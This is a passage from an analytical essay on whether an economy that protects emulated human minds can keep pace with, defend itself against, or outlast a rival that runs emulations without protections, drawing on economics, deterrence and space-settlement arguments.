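A government could also hold the shares itself. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares ways of sharing capital income once AI can do all human work. Trammell and Ho point out that a state investment fund collects dividends and votes as a shareholder wherever a company operates or moves. Citizens who own shares directly do the same without depending on the state. By contrast, a cash income funded by taxes is only as safe as the government's ability to tax companies within its borders.

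Outside investors might earn lower returns than the lax economy's own investors. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, and many of the fastest-growing firms accept money only from large investors. A guest interviewed by Robert Wiblin said that the English aristocracy owned the land, had political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, but mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. A protecting economy that owned only land and old companies could miss out in the same way.

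Bostrom has considered a future in which most biological humans are idle investors living on meagre savings. *Superintelligence 18*, a post from an online reading group on his 2014 book, replied that this seemed unlikely because humans would do well if they had some capital, did not multiply too fast and did not lose too much property to theft or clever manoeuvring. One commenter countered that less efficient groups would have to defend their property forever. Bostrom had made a similar argument in 2004.

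### Living off work the law forbids

A country that bans a practice at home but profits from it abroad is open to a charge of hypocrisy. In an economy that grows by reinvestment, foreign investors can less easily argue that if they sold their shares, someone else would buy them and little would change. Normally, when one investor withdraws, capital becomes scarcer and the higher return attracts others, but this doesn't happen if the return doesn't depend on how much capital there is. If the two economies started out equal and the protecting country's residents moved half their capital to the lax one, the lax economy would be 50% larger, with correspondingly more emulations working without protection.

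Residents of the protecting economy could invest only in companies that treat emulations well, and accept a lower return. Or they could invest in companies that don't, and argue that the profits will let them protect more emulations later. But that means accepting harm now for a benefit that depends on the lax economy continuing to pay them.

A lax government could seize the assets. Suppose that residents of the country with idle machines face a constant yearly risk of losing everything they hold abroad. If the risk is 5 percent, under the Kelly rule they should keep three quarters of their wealth abroad, and their long-run growth averages about 0.78 a year. If it is 10 percent, they should keep half abroad, and growth falls to about 0.73. At 20 percent or more, they should keep everything at home.

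The risk would probably rise over time. While the two economies are of similar size, each can threaten to retaliate if the other seizes its property. Once one is 99 times as large as the other, it has little to lose from retaliation. Trammell and Patel make a similar point about tax havens, which today are small enough for other countries to sanction with little harm to themselves. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America if they failed to report accounts held by Americans. When growth comes from capital, a haven could attract so much capital that it outgrew any country that wanted to sanction it.

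Trammell and Ho discuss fitting valuable equipment with a switch that lets its owner shut it down or destroy it, an extreme safeguard that might deter a government from seizing a power station. But a switch on computers that run emulations would let a foreign shareholder kill or suspend the emulations, so a country that protects them could hardly use this safeguard.

### Keeping foreign buyers out

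Governments already restrict foreign ownership. In 2018 New Zealand banned most foreigners from buying existing homes, and their share of home sales fell from about 3 percent to well under 1 percent. House prices still rose steeply in 2020 and 2021, so the ban did not keep housing cheap. In 2025 the government announced an exception for holders of investor visas who buy homes worth at least NZ$5 million. A law like this can reduce foreign purchases, but it will last only if governments keep turning down rich buyers.

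American law lets the president block foreign takeovers that threaten national security. President Biden used this power in January 2025 to stop Japan's Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel. President Trump approved the purchase that June, after Nippon Steel agreed to give the government a "golden share", which carries a veto over decisions such as closing certain plants or moving the headquarters. The profits now go to a foreign owner, while the American government keeps some control. A protecting economy could use a golden share to stop a foreign buyer from moving an acquired company's computers abroad.

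Limits on buyers do not stop residents from investing elsewhere, which may be the larger danger. To prevent that, a government would have to control money leaving the country, which would also stop residents from hedging with foreign shares. In theory, such controls need not ruin investors. Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2019) found that when some people cannot trade every asset, everyone still survives in the market if all have correct beliefs and equal patience and if, of any two people, one can trade everything the other can. However, their model limits which risks people can trade, and a permanently lower return would be a bigger handicap.

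Taxing land might work better than restricting who can buy it. Trammell and Patel point out that a land tax neither slows growth nor drives capital abroad, because landlords cannot take the land with them. If resources earn 5 percent of income, a tax on them could pay for at most half of a welfare programme that cost a tenth of output. But foreign landlords would pay the tax too, so a government that collected most of the rent would lose little even if investors from lax economies bought all the country's land.

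### Paying lax economies to change their rules

A protecting economy with a large early lead might try to end the race by paying its rival to protect emulations too. If it is ten times as large as its rival, and protections would cost the rival a tenth of its output, full compensation would take 1 percent of the payer's output.

This low price would rise over time. Under steady growth with a gap of 0.2, the rival grows by about 22 percent a year relative to the payer. A government that waited five years to make the offer would have to pay 2.7 percent of its output. After 11.5 years it would have to pay 10 percent, and after 23 years more than its entire output.

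An early offer does not solve the problem if the rival invests the money. Compensation would let the rival protect its emulations and still invest half its output, so it would keep growing at 0.9. If the payer took the payments from its own investment, they would reach a tenth of its output in about eight and a half years and use up all its investment in about eleven.

The payer could insist that the rival invest no more than 40 percent of its output and spend the compensation on consumption. Both economies would then grow at a rate of 0.7, and the price would stay at 1 percent. But after 20 years the rival's economy would be only about 1/55 of the size it would otherwise have been. Leaders might accept this if they mainly wanted comfort in the present, but those who wanted power would demand far more compensation.

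A protecting economy with a tenfold lead could buy all of its lax rival's companies for about a tenth of its own capital and run them humanely, instead of negotiating. But the sellers could use the money to build new companies under the same lax laws. A lax economy that tried to buy out a protecting one would have the same problem, except where it bought land.

Britain paid for a similar reform in 1817, when it gave Spain £400,000 in return for a treaty that ended the Spanish slave trade from 1820. Traders still carried enslaved Africans to Cuba illegally into the 1860s, despite British naval patrols. A protecting economy could reduce the risk of similar violations by paying each year only after inspecting the rival's computers. The agreement would also need to cover every country able to run emulations. Otherwise, some could adopt lax rules in the hope of being paid to give them up.

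## Could a lax economy overpower a protecting one?

If a lax economy could not buy what it wanted from a protecting one, it might use force. Its chances of success would depend on how much military power it could draw from its greater size and how much harder it is to take territory than to hold it.

### From economic size to military power

Output alone is a poor guide to military strength. Beckley (2018) pointed out in *The power of nations* that gross domestic product and military budgets measure a country's resources without subtracting what it must spend on policing, protecting and serving its people. Both therefore overstate the strength of poor countries with large populations. Beckley found that measures that subtract these costs better predict the outcomes of great powers' wars and disputes over the past 200 years.

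Emulations on subsistence wages cost little to maintain, so a lax economy would have more to spare for war than a protecting one of the same size. In the running example, whose figures are invented, the protecting economy owes its emulations a tenth of output. If it kept paying them during a war, it would have roughly a tenth less to fight with. Its slower growth ordinarily reduces its strength relative to the lax economy by about that much in six months, so protection would weaken it militarily mainly by slowing its growth.

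Income per person also matters to military power today. In an earlier study described by The Wilson Quarterly (2010), Beckley found that democracy and Western culture did not explain differences in military power between countries with the same income per person. A protecting economy would look strong by this measure because its emulations would be richer. But income per person is associated with military strength largely because rich countries have better technology and better-educated people. A lax economy's workers could be highly skilled even if they were poor, because they could all be copies of excellent engineers.

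Fast growth would make old arsenals less important. Suppose a country spends a constant share of its output on weapons, its output grows at 0.9 a year, and a tenth of its weapons wear out each year. Almost two thirds of its arsenal would then be less than a year old. A country that started with by far the strongest army could lose that advantage soon after a rival outgrew it.

Winning a war is also easier than governing the losers. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. A lax conqueror might have less trouble if it resembled the state Shulman imagined, which staffed its police with copies of one loyal emulation, perhaps with one officer for every other resident.

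### Accepting losses that others could not

Shulman thought a large enough lead could let one power disarm the rest, but his example of a war between two societies doesn't depend on such a lead. Both societies have weapons of mass destruction. One consists of superorganisms, whose members willingly die for the group's aims, and the other of individuals who care about their own survival. Either could completely destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's inhabitants. Each individual would therefore face a 90 percent chance of death if their society attacked. The same losses would be no worse for the superorganisms than everyday deletion and replacement, and they could use the spoils of war to build hardware for new copies.

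A simple formula shows why this weakens deterrence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates the smallest prize that would justify a first strike as

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance of destroying the other side's weapons before it can fire them, D is the harm from retaliation if that fails, and I is the cost of attacking. If attacking costs 1, retaliation does 100 units of harm and the strike has an even chance of success, the prize must be worth at least 102. If the attackers count the same retaliation as only 1 unit of harm, a prize worth 3 is enough. The formula also assumes that attackers gain nothing if the other side retaliates, but Shulman's superorganisms would still collect the prize.

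Superorganisms would still have reasons not to attack. They might not mind dying, but they would need their computers and power stations. If retaliation destroyed 90 percent of those too, an economy growing at 0.9 a year would need about two and a half years to rebuild. During that time, any country that had been its equal and stayed out of the war would be ten times its size. Shulman's example has only two powers, so there is no third country to take advantage of the winner's weakness.

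A lax economy might also gain little from conquering its neighbour. If it were 99 times as large, four more days of growth could add as much output as capturing the neighbour's whole economy intact. Its leaders would have a stronger motive if they wanted land, feared an attack or hoped to spread their values.

A protecting society could also replace its dead, as a superorganism could, if its government kept a backup of every emulation in a safe place. Hanson observed in 1994 that recently backed-up soldiers need not fear death, and that their commanders would lose hardware but not the soldiers' skills and experience. People disagree about whether being restored from a backup counts as survival. Shulman cited a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Somewhat more than a third believed or leaned towards believing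 that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies.

Hanson saw such soldiers as another case of labour getting cheaper, so he thought little could be inferred from them about whether attacking or defending costs less. This is a good objection to predicting conquest from copying alone. Shulman's example concerns willingness to fight rather than cost, but he assumes that a first strike can completely destroy the other power, and emulations alone do not make that more likely.

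Hanson noted in his essay that groups within one society rarely try to overthrow each other, while violence is more common between groups that live apart and have different cultures. This is another reason to worry, because lax and protecting countries would be separated in this way and would also disagree about whether deleting an emulation is murder.

### Multiplying defence and fixed deterrents

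Defence could protect a smaller country either by making its forces more effective or by making any attack unacceptable to the attacker. These two kinds of protection have very different consequences when one side keeps growing faster.

When defence has a large advantage, each unit of defensive spending offsets several units of spending on attack. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the offence-defence balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If that ratio is 3 to 1, an attacker must spend three times as much as the defender to take territory.

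An advantage of this kind is a head start, which eventually runs out unless the growth gap closes. With a growth gap of 0.2, a threefold advantage offsets five and a half years of slower growth, and a twentyfold advantage offsets ln(20)/0.2 = 15 years. A country that also started out ten times as large would gain another 11.5 years. If it found protections that barely slowed its growth, such as giving emulations leisure while others cover their shifts, the twentyfold advantage would last about 125 years.

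The country must also pay for its defences. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that states are best off when defence has a large advantage, because they can deter attacks cheaply. They are worst off when attackers have a moderate advantage, because they need large forces to keep the peace and the wars that still occur are large. In the running example, if a protecting economy moved another tenth of its output from investment to weapons, its growth gap would double to 0.4, unless its rival had to do the same. With that gap, the twentyfold advantage would last 7.5 years instead of 15.

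A fixed deterrent threatens enough harm to make an attack not worthwhile, however much larger the attacker is. Assadi suggested that a nuclear-armed coalition with only 5 percent of world output might have considerable leverage over one with the other 95 percent. In the running example, a protecting economy that started equal to its rival would fall to 5 percent of their combined output after about 15 years. Assadi's example is North Korea, whose output he put at about a twentieth of South Korea's. It has far more than a twentieth of South Korea's political influence because it has nuclear weapons and could devastate Seoul with artillery.

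Winter-Levy made the same point about Russia. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, but the United States cannot push Russia very far on matters such as its territory or the survival of its government. He said the outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on strength than on who cares more and will run the greater risk. This should help a protecting country defend its own laws at home, because it would probably care more about them than the attacker would.

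A deterrent may need to grow as fast as the rival's industry. Suppose a protecting country's weapons could initially destroy 90 percent of a lax rival's industry, and that its arsenal grows at 0.7 a year while the rival's industry grows at 0.9. Retaliation would destroy only 12 percent of that industry after ten years, and less than 2 percent after 20. Leaders who cared about their own lives or cities might still find that unacceptable, however large their economy had become. Superorganisms with different values might accept the loss, so the same deterrent may fail against them.

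### Barriers that fail all at once

Assadi's account of early farming shows why a lasting defence might matter. Farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, take up farming or die, so farming could spread even if nobody preferred it.

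Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands escaped this competition. Assadi suggests that the Andaman islanders in the Indian Ocean may have been among them, because farming peoples, however numerous, could not yet cross the sea to reach them. Distance no longer protected the islanders once ships could make the journey, although some of them still live much as their ancestors did.

A protecting economy with a fixed deterrent would be in a similar position. A single invention could expose it, and a larger rival would probably have more researchers looking for such an invention. But the economy would not become steadily less safe as its rival grew, as it would with multiplying defence.

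Assadi notes that technology could also favour attackers so strongly that they would not need to be much richer. If only one nuclear power learned to block missiles, it might be able to conquer the world. If every country learned to block them, the one with the strongest conventional forces might conquer the world instead, and economic size would matter again. In the very long run, distance might once more protect people. Some writers expect defence to have an advantage in space, and in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of each other's reach.

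### How growth changes the balance

A ratio such as 3 to 1 can change as armies grow. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that when both sides increase their investment together, this often helps the attacker at first and later helps the defender.

Their model of an invasion shows why. Suppose a border has ten points where an enemy might attack, and only one unit of force can usefully fit at each. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker concentrates its forces at a few points, but needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through.

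If each side has one unit in total, the attacker puts it all in one place, where the defender has a tenth of a unit, and 0.8 of a unit breaks through. With two or three units each, 1.2 units break through. With five each, none break through, because the defender has half a unit in every place and the attacker can fit at most one unit in any place.

Garfinkel and Dafoe were mainly interested in sides that grow together, but their formula also applies to a country whose rival grows faster. In their model, defence multiplies the defender's strength until five units fill the border, after which an attacker of any size fails. If the protecting economy's army grew at 0.7 a year, it would get from one unit to five in 2.3 years, and from then on its rival's greater size would not help the rival win.

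This result comes from an idealised model with only one round of fighting, so an attacker with a much larger economy might still win by replacing its losses and attacking again. Better weapons could also let it fit more force at each point. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that more realistic assumptions did not seem to change the basic pattern for sides that grow together, but they had not studied repeated attacks in depth.

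They found the same pattern in computer security, which would be especially important to people who are software. Suppose a country's systems contain ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. If each finds one, the attacker can expect to have found 0.9 flaws that the defender missed. If each finds five, the attacker can expect to have found 2.5. If the defender finds all ten, the attacker has none, however hard it searches. Emulated programmers could make such thorough searching affordable, but defenders would also need to find flaws faster than their own growing economy introduced new ones.

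Missile defence is probably an exception. Interceptors sometimes miss, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that a defender could fire enough of them to form an unbroken wall. If the numbers of missiles and interceptors both grow tenfold, about ten times as many missiles get through. This may favour a small country with a nuclear deterrent, since the larger country has to stop its retaliation, but not if the larger country keeps building more interceptors per missile.

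### Could better technology defeat nuclear retaliation?

Several writers in 2025 and 2026 asked whether advanced AI could let one country disarm a nuclear rival. The question also applies to emulations, since either technology could give a country a huge number of fast-working engineers.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official interviewed alongside Winter-Levy by 80,000 Hours, said that a country could escape retaliation by destroying all of its rival's weapons, cutting off the orders to fire them or intercepting them in flight. Both expected deterrence to survive, though they were far from certain. An attacker would have to find every weapon and strike them all at once, without being able to rehearse. Its rival would also respond to each new method with countermeasures, and would not need the best technology to do so.

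They disagreed that destroying most of an arsenal is obviously enough. Many academics think that if AI helped the United States destroy 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons, the remaining 10 percent would still be devastating. But American policy has long treated limiting the damage as worthwhile, since losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Winter-Levy considered how much damage is unacceptable to be a political question rather than a technical one. Superorganisms would presumably accept far more damage than today's governments would.

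Deterrence would be less secure if technology improved faster than countries could adapt. Winter-Levy expected this to create periods when a country might believe it could attack safely. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) similarly warns that countries usually take a very long time to modify strategic systems, although it argues that constant innovation could probably always preserve the ability to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation, at the risk of an arms race. If economies doubled every year or faster, even a short delay could leave a country vulnerable.

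Pimpale (2026) is more pessimistic. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, he argues that deterrence has lasted because defeating a nuclear arsenal costs much more than maintaining one. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. If a large lead in AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the other side's costs stayed the same, stopping a missile would cost less than building one.

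His prices show that a technological lead could matter much more than size. Suppose each interceptor works half the time, independently of the others, so that firing ten at each missile lets only about one missile in a thousand through. At $10 million each, the interceptors would cost 100 times as much as the missiles. If the two countries started with equal economies and spent the same share of output, the lax one would need 23 years to afford this defense with a growth gap of 0.2. If interceptors cost $100,000 each, it could afford them immediately.

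But Pimpale compares a country that has advanced AI with one that lags behind. A protecting economy would have emulated engineers too. It would pay them more or give them more leisure, but that wouldn't necessarily make its weapons ten times as expensive. Costs would probably diverge that far only if the lax economy made better inventions and kept them secret. A country that banned emulations altogether would be in much greater danger.

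Fear could start a war even if neither side could disarm the other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the mere impression that a rival could locate a country's nuclear weapons might undermine deterrence. The side that is falling behind might also attack first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) raises the possibility that states would risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get its way in everything indefinitely. A protecting economy that was still ahead but expected to be overtaken would also be tempted to attack first, so either economy could be the aggressor.

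A weakening country might also make its deterrent more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automating nuclear launch decisions could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the more confident states are that they could retaliate, the less likely they are to use AI dangerously. A protecting country would therefore be safer if it strengthened its deterrent well before it fell far behind.

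### What a secure border cannot protect

Even a perfect deterrent protects only what a country would credibly go to war over. Goldstein and Salib point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that America's nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten America's existence. They argue that if deterrence holds, a country that loses the race for advanced AI could still defend its own territory but would lose much of its power elsewhere. The winner could fight proxy wars with little fear of losing.

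A protecting economy could keep its own laws and still be unable to help emulations in other countries. It also could not plausibly threaten nuclear war each time a lax rival built a power station on unclaimed land or seabed, or in space. If the two economies began with half each of all the resources in use, and the protecting one kept its half but added nothing, it would hold about 0.1 percent of the total after its rival's holdings had doubled ten times.

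## Could a protecting economy keep pace, or wait until growth ends?

A country that protects emulated minds might be able to defend its borders but still see its share of the world economy shrink to a tiny fraction as its rival grows. Its share would stop falling if it could copy its rival's inventions fast enough, or if its rival ran out of room to grow. A government could also try to avoid the decline by delaying protections until growth ended.

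### Copying what others invent

Inventing a technology is usually harder than copying it. In his Forethought essay, Davidson found this the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the world. In the twentieth century, Japan and China grew much faster than the United States by adopting existing technology. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques.

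A leading country could try to stop this technological diffusion, but it would have to restrict its own companies' exports. A foreign buyer can take a robot apart, or train a new AI system on the outputs of a rented one. No country has most of the world's factories, so companies would also often want to build new machines abroad. Davidson thought that only a large, coordinated effort could prevent foreigners from copying the technology. A small group that had seized power might make that effort, as might a bloc of allies determined to outgrow its ideological enemies. A lax economy might not, since many of its businesses would profit from selling their emulations' inventions to foreigners.

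The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed. He had suggested that even Israel could outgrow the world with a long enough lead. Drawing on his post *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he argued that people spy, leak secrets and dissect foreign products at a human pace. If the leader's economy sped up a hundredfold, others would still need months or years to copy a product, and by then it would be obsolete. Leaks might also stop once machines did the research, because no human would know the secrets.

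Davidson replied that copying technology should speed up as much as inventing it if the followers have advanced AI too. Kokotajlo largely accepted this, but he had been imagining followers with only human engineers. A protecting economy would have emulated engineers, who might work fewer hours than their rivals but not a hundred times fewer.

Emulations might also leak more secrets than AI systems, since they have human motives. Anyone who smuggled out a copy of one engineer would get everything she knew. A lax economy could reduce this risk by staffing its laboratories with loyal superorganisms.

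### Poorer, but growing as fast

Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2017), in *Asymmetric Growth and Institutions in an Interdependent World*, modelled countries that share technology but reward their entrepreneurs differently. "Cutthroat" countries pay successful entrepreneurs much more than unsuccessful ones, which makes them work harder at inventing. "Cuddly" countries pay both the same. They invent less, but they can build on the leader's inventions. A follower's technology grows at the rate

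g × (N / n)^φ

where N is the leader's level of technology, n is the follower's, g measures how inventive the follower is and φ measures how much it gains from being behind. As a follower falls further behind, it has more to copy and grows faster. Eventually it grows as fast as the leader and stays poorer by a fixed proportion.

We can assume that the made-up growth rates in the running example come from inventions. The lax economy leads and grows at 0.9 a year, while the protecting one would grow at only 0.7 if it had nothing extra to copy. Its technology would settle at 78 percent of the leader's level if φ is 1, 60 percent if φ is a half, and only 8 percent if φ is a tenth. Diffusion would thus let the protecting economy eventually grow as fast as the leader, but if diffusion is slow, it could still remain very far behind.

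In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, cuddly countries may be better off than the cutthroat leader despite being poorer, because they insure their people against failure. But they depend on another country being cutthroat. If the leader became cuddly too, growth would slow everywhere, so it doesn't switch. A strong social democratic party can commit one country to cuddly policies, which leads another to adopt cutthroat ones. If emulation economies worked like this, one country's firm commitment to protection might make its rival more determined to stay lax.

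Copying a rival's inventions helps much less when growth comes from reinvestment. The protecting economy in the running example falls behind because it buys fewer machines each year, though its machines are as good as its rival's. Suppose both economies adopt an invention that doubles what each unit of capital produces. The lax economy then grows at 0.5 × 4 − 0.1 = 1.9 a year and the protecting one at 0.4 × 4 − 0.1 = 1.5, so the gap between their growth rates widens from 0.2 to 0.4. If the protecting economy could not copy the invention, the gap would widen to 1.2.

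A follower also saves the cost of research. If the lax economy had to move a tenth of its output from investment to research, and the protecting economy could copy the results for free, both would invest 40 percent of output in new capital. The protecting economy could then pay for its emulations' welfare and still grow as fast as its rival.

### What a delay costs

Even free ideas take time to spread. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) considers what would happen to poor countries if AI sped up growth in rich ones. In 1800, income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's. Today it is about a twenty-fifth, although the benefits of the Industrial Revolution eventually reached both. A constant delay produces a wider gap once growth speeds up, as in Davidson's example of a country that stays 14 years ahead.

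In the essay's main scenario, AI takes 15 years to automate rich economies, which end up growing at about 18 percent a year, and poor countries follow ten years later. The delay leaves average income in poor countries at about a fifth of what immediate adoption would have given them. If growth then stays high everywhere, the gap stops widening but never closes. If the boost from AI is temporary, poor countries catch up because they still benefit from it after rich ones have slowed down. They could also catch up if later growth depended on ideas that anyone can copy for free. According to the essay, this is unlikely because most of the gains will probably require expensive machines.

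Poor countries adopt machines late partly because wages are low and they lack money, reliable electricity and experienced managers. A protecting economy may have none of these problems, but it might delay the use of emulations by making them more expensive to employ. In Coefficient Giving's model, the delay depends on how long machine costs take to fall enough to offset a country's cost disadvantage. If a welfare standard doubled the cost of employing an emulation, and costs halved every two years, as Hanson assumed for computers, employers would switch each job to emulations two years later than without the standard. If the standard raised the cost by only a quarter, the delay would be about eight months.

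If growth is 3 percent a year, a two-year delay leaves the leader about 6 percent larger than the follower. At the lax economy's rate of 0.9, the leader would be six times as large, and if economies doubled every month, almost 17 million times as large. A constant delay doesn't change the follower's long-run growth rate, but when growth is this fast, the resulting gap in size could decide which economy dominates.

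### Inventions made by forbidden means

Suppose engineers in a lax economy design a better steel mill by altering a million copies of one woman's mind and deleting those that perform badly. A protecting country would have to decide whether to let its own companies use the design.

Germany has faced a similar question about embryonic stem cells. It bans destroying embryos to make new stem cell lines but lets scientists import existing lines under strict conditions. According to EuroStemCell's *Regulation of stem cell research in Germany*, the 2002 law admitted only lines made before 1 January of that year. In 2008, after pressure from scientists, the German parliament, the Bundestag, moved the date to 1 May 2007. The Bundestag's English text of the law also excludes lines if embryo donors were paid. Officials may not reject a line simply because it came from human embryos.

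A cut-off date lets German scientists benefit from past embryo destruction without creating demand for more. Moving the date weakens this safeguard, because foreign laboratories may expect the date to move again.

A protecting economy could set a similar date for inventions made by mistreating emulations, but a fixed date would exclude more of the world's technology every year. It could instead accept any invention that was at least a year old. If inventions drove the leader's growth at 0.9 a year, the protecting economy's technology would stay at about 41 percent of the leader's level. But foreign inventors would know they could sell to it after only a year. It could remove this incentive by copying the inventions without paying, but its rival would probably consider that theft.

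Highly trained emulations pose a harder problem than steel mills because they are people as well as products. A protecting country could take in an emulation produced by such experiments and treat her well, but paying her makers would help fund the next experiments.

### When growth runs out

Different growth rates can widen the gap in size between two economies only while at least one is still growing. Davidson pointed out that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. An economy that went from using all the sunlight reaching Earth to using all the Sun's output could therefore grow roughly a billionfold, or about 30 doublings.

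Suppose two economies start out equal, each has room for D doublings, and the slower one grows at a fraction r of the faster one's rate. When the faster one runs out of room, it is

2^(D × (1 − r))

times as large as the other. The result depends only on the ratio of the growth rates, so it is the same whether economies double every month or every decade.

In the running example, the lax economy completes 30 doublings in about 23 years. The table shows how far ahead it would be then, and how much longer the protecting economy would need to complete its own 30. The figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

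| Protecting economy's yearly growth | How many times larger the lax economy is when it stops | Extra years the protecting economy needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.876 (leisure, with other emulations covering the shifts) | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.855 (5 percent slower than the lax economy) | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.70 (a tenth of output moved from investment to welfare) | 100 | 6.6 |
| 0.54 (the same, plus leisure that leaves machines idle) | 4,100 | 15 |

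A protecting economy that grew only 5 percent more slowly would therefore never be much smaller than its rival. If it grew at 0.7, it would fall far behind but could still catch up within seven years, provided each side kept its own resources. If each had a right to half the Sun's output, each would end up with about half of all production. The protecting economy's main problem would be surviving the years when its rival was up to 100 times as large.

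Thirty doublings is a rough limit. A shortage of raw materials could stop growth earlier, while more efficient use of energy, or energy from other stars, could extend it. Every ten further doublings would multiply the lax economy's final lead by 4.7 if the protecting economy grew at 0.7, but by only 1.4 if it grew 5 percent more slowly than its rival.

### Who claims the Sun's energy?

The slower economy can catch up only if unclaimed resources remain. If resources go to whoever reaches them first, the lax economy could fill the solar system and keep it. The protecting economy would then permanently hold about 1 percent of the total if it grew at 0.7 times its rival's rate, or about a quarter if it grew 5 percent more slowly than its rival.

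Davidson described how this could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose the leading country produces 90 percent of world output because it has the best technology. It will eventually reach the limits of technology, and other countries will then catch up. If it claims 90 percent of the solar system's resources before that happens, they can match its technology but not its output.

Davidson was less sure that a country could use space to increase its share of world output, and he did not try to settle the question. A country with 60 percent of output might be able to claim only about 60 percent of the new resources, especially if others feared that it would dominate them once it had everything. But arriving first might bring large advantages, and the leader might win the others over by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty.

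A protecting economy that started out ahead could use the same strategy. With a tenfold head start in the running example, it would still be 3.7 times as large as its rival after five years. If countries then claimed resources in space in proportion to their size, it would get 79 percent. If space became accessible only after 23 years, it would get 9 percent. A head start that only delays being overtaken on Earth could therefore secure most of the resources in space, if it lasts until countries can claim them.

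### Racing first and protecting later

Shulman took this idea much further in 2012. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives. The "Locusts" care only about expanding as fast as possible, and spend nothing on happiness. The Eudaimonians could expand almost as fast if they waited to create happy lives until they had reached the most distant galaxies they could.

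Shulman expected this plan to hardly slow the Eudaimonians. Both civilisations would send out probes that build copies of themselves, and every probe would need a vast amount of data for navigation and manufacturing. An instruction to create good lives later might add a billionth to that data. Since most of a probe's mass would be machinery and fuel, he thought the extra data might slow it by a trillionth. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind by the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years.

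Even a tiny disadvantage would decide the outcome if the competition never ended, but the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach. Shulman also thought that error-correcting codes could preserve the original instruction through many generations of copying.

The Locusts might still gain speed by burning whole solar systems as fuel. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, warned that a civilisation that wanted to live in those systems would be reluctant to do the same. Such a civilisation also could not negotiate a slower race, because the Locusts have no other use for the resources. Shulman's answer was that the Eudaimonians would burn resources too, as long as this gained them enough new territory, and would stop as fewer places remained to reach.

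In a related argument, the AI researcher Paul Christiano claimed in 2013 that competition mainly favours patience rather than selfishness. Anyone who cares about the distant future, for whatever reason, should want to survive and gather resources now. An altruist who plans ahead will therefore compete as hard as an egoist, and differ only in how she eventually uses those resources. Altruism has been at a disadvantage because animals do not plan that far ahead, and because parents cannot reliably pass on their values to their children. Minds that could reproduce without changing their values would not have the second problem.

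Acemoglu and colleagues compare South Korea and Taiwan to the followers in their model that start out cutthroat to catch up and become cuddly once they are richer.

Shulman's probes can carry a promise of future happiness as a few lines of data, and they need not contain anyone who suffers on the journey. In an emulation economy, however, the workers who build the power stations are the people the government wants to protect. The government can promise to protect emulations later with almost no loss of growth, but only by leaving them unprotected now.

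### Would anyone still want protection?

Christiano and Hanson both thought that copying minds would pass on values reliably, but they drew very different conclusions. In 1994, Hanson argued that human evolution is too slow to keep up with a changing world, but that emulations could reproduce fast enough for selection to shape their values again. Selection would work against emulations that were too reluctant to copy themselves, as well as those that did so recklessly because they liked company. He expected the most successful emulations to be those whose choices gave their copies the highest long-run financial return.

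Hanson also expected attitudes to death to change. Many people would refuse to make a copy that could earn a fortune but would most likely run out of money and lose its hardware. Others might see the copy's death as little worse than being too drunk to remember a party, since they would lose only what had happened since they last made a copy. He thought selection would favour the second group.

Christiano's argument allows for this, because a patient altruist could accept those risks as a means to an end. But few altruists may be able to care so little about their own deaths for decades and still want to protect others from deletion. If lenders choose to copy the emulations who mind deletion least, an economy that waits for growth to end could be full of emulations who no longer see why anyone needs protection. Some might be content, which would make the original rules less important, but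 others might only have learned not to complain.

Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, accepted that some altruists would survive by competing as hard as everyone else, but expected them to remain a minority. Companies and governments also plan strategically, and an egoist who hopes to live for billions of years has as much reason to be patient as an altruist. He thought powerful agents would keep cooperating because it benefits them, but that compassion for the powerless might not survive. Emulations who earn subsistence wages and have nothing to bargain with would need that compassion.

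Tomasik also noted that values change unpredictably even when selection is weak. This could matter even within the running example's 23 years, because an emulation that ran a thousand times faster than a human would experience them as 23,000 years. A government could store copies of the citizens who had promised to introduce protections, then wake them when growth ended and let them decide. This would work only if whoever held power by then was willing to wake and obey them.

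### The emulations who live before the change

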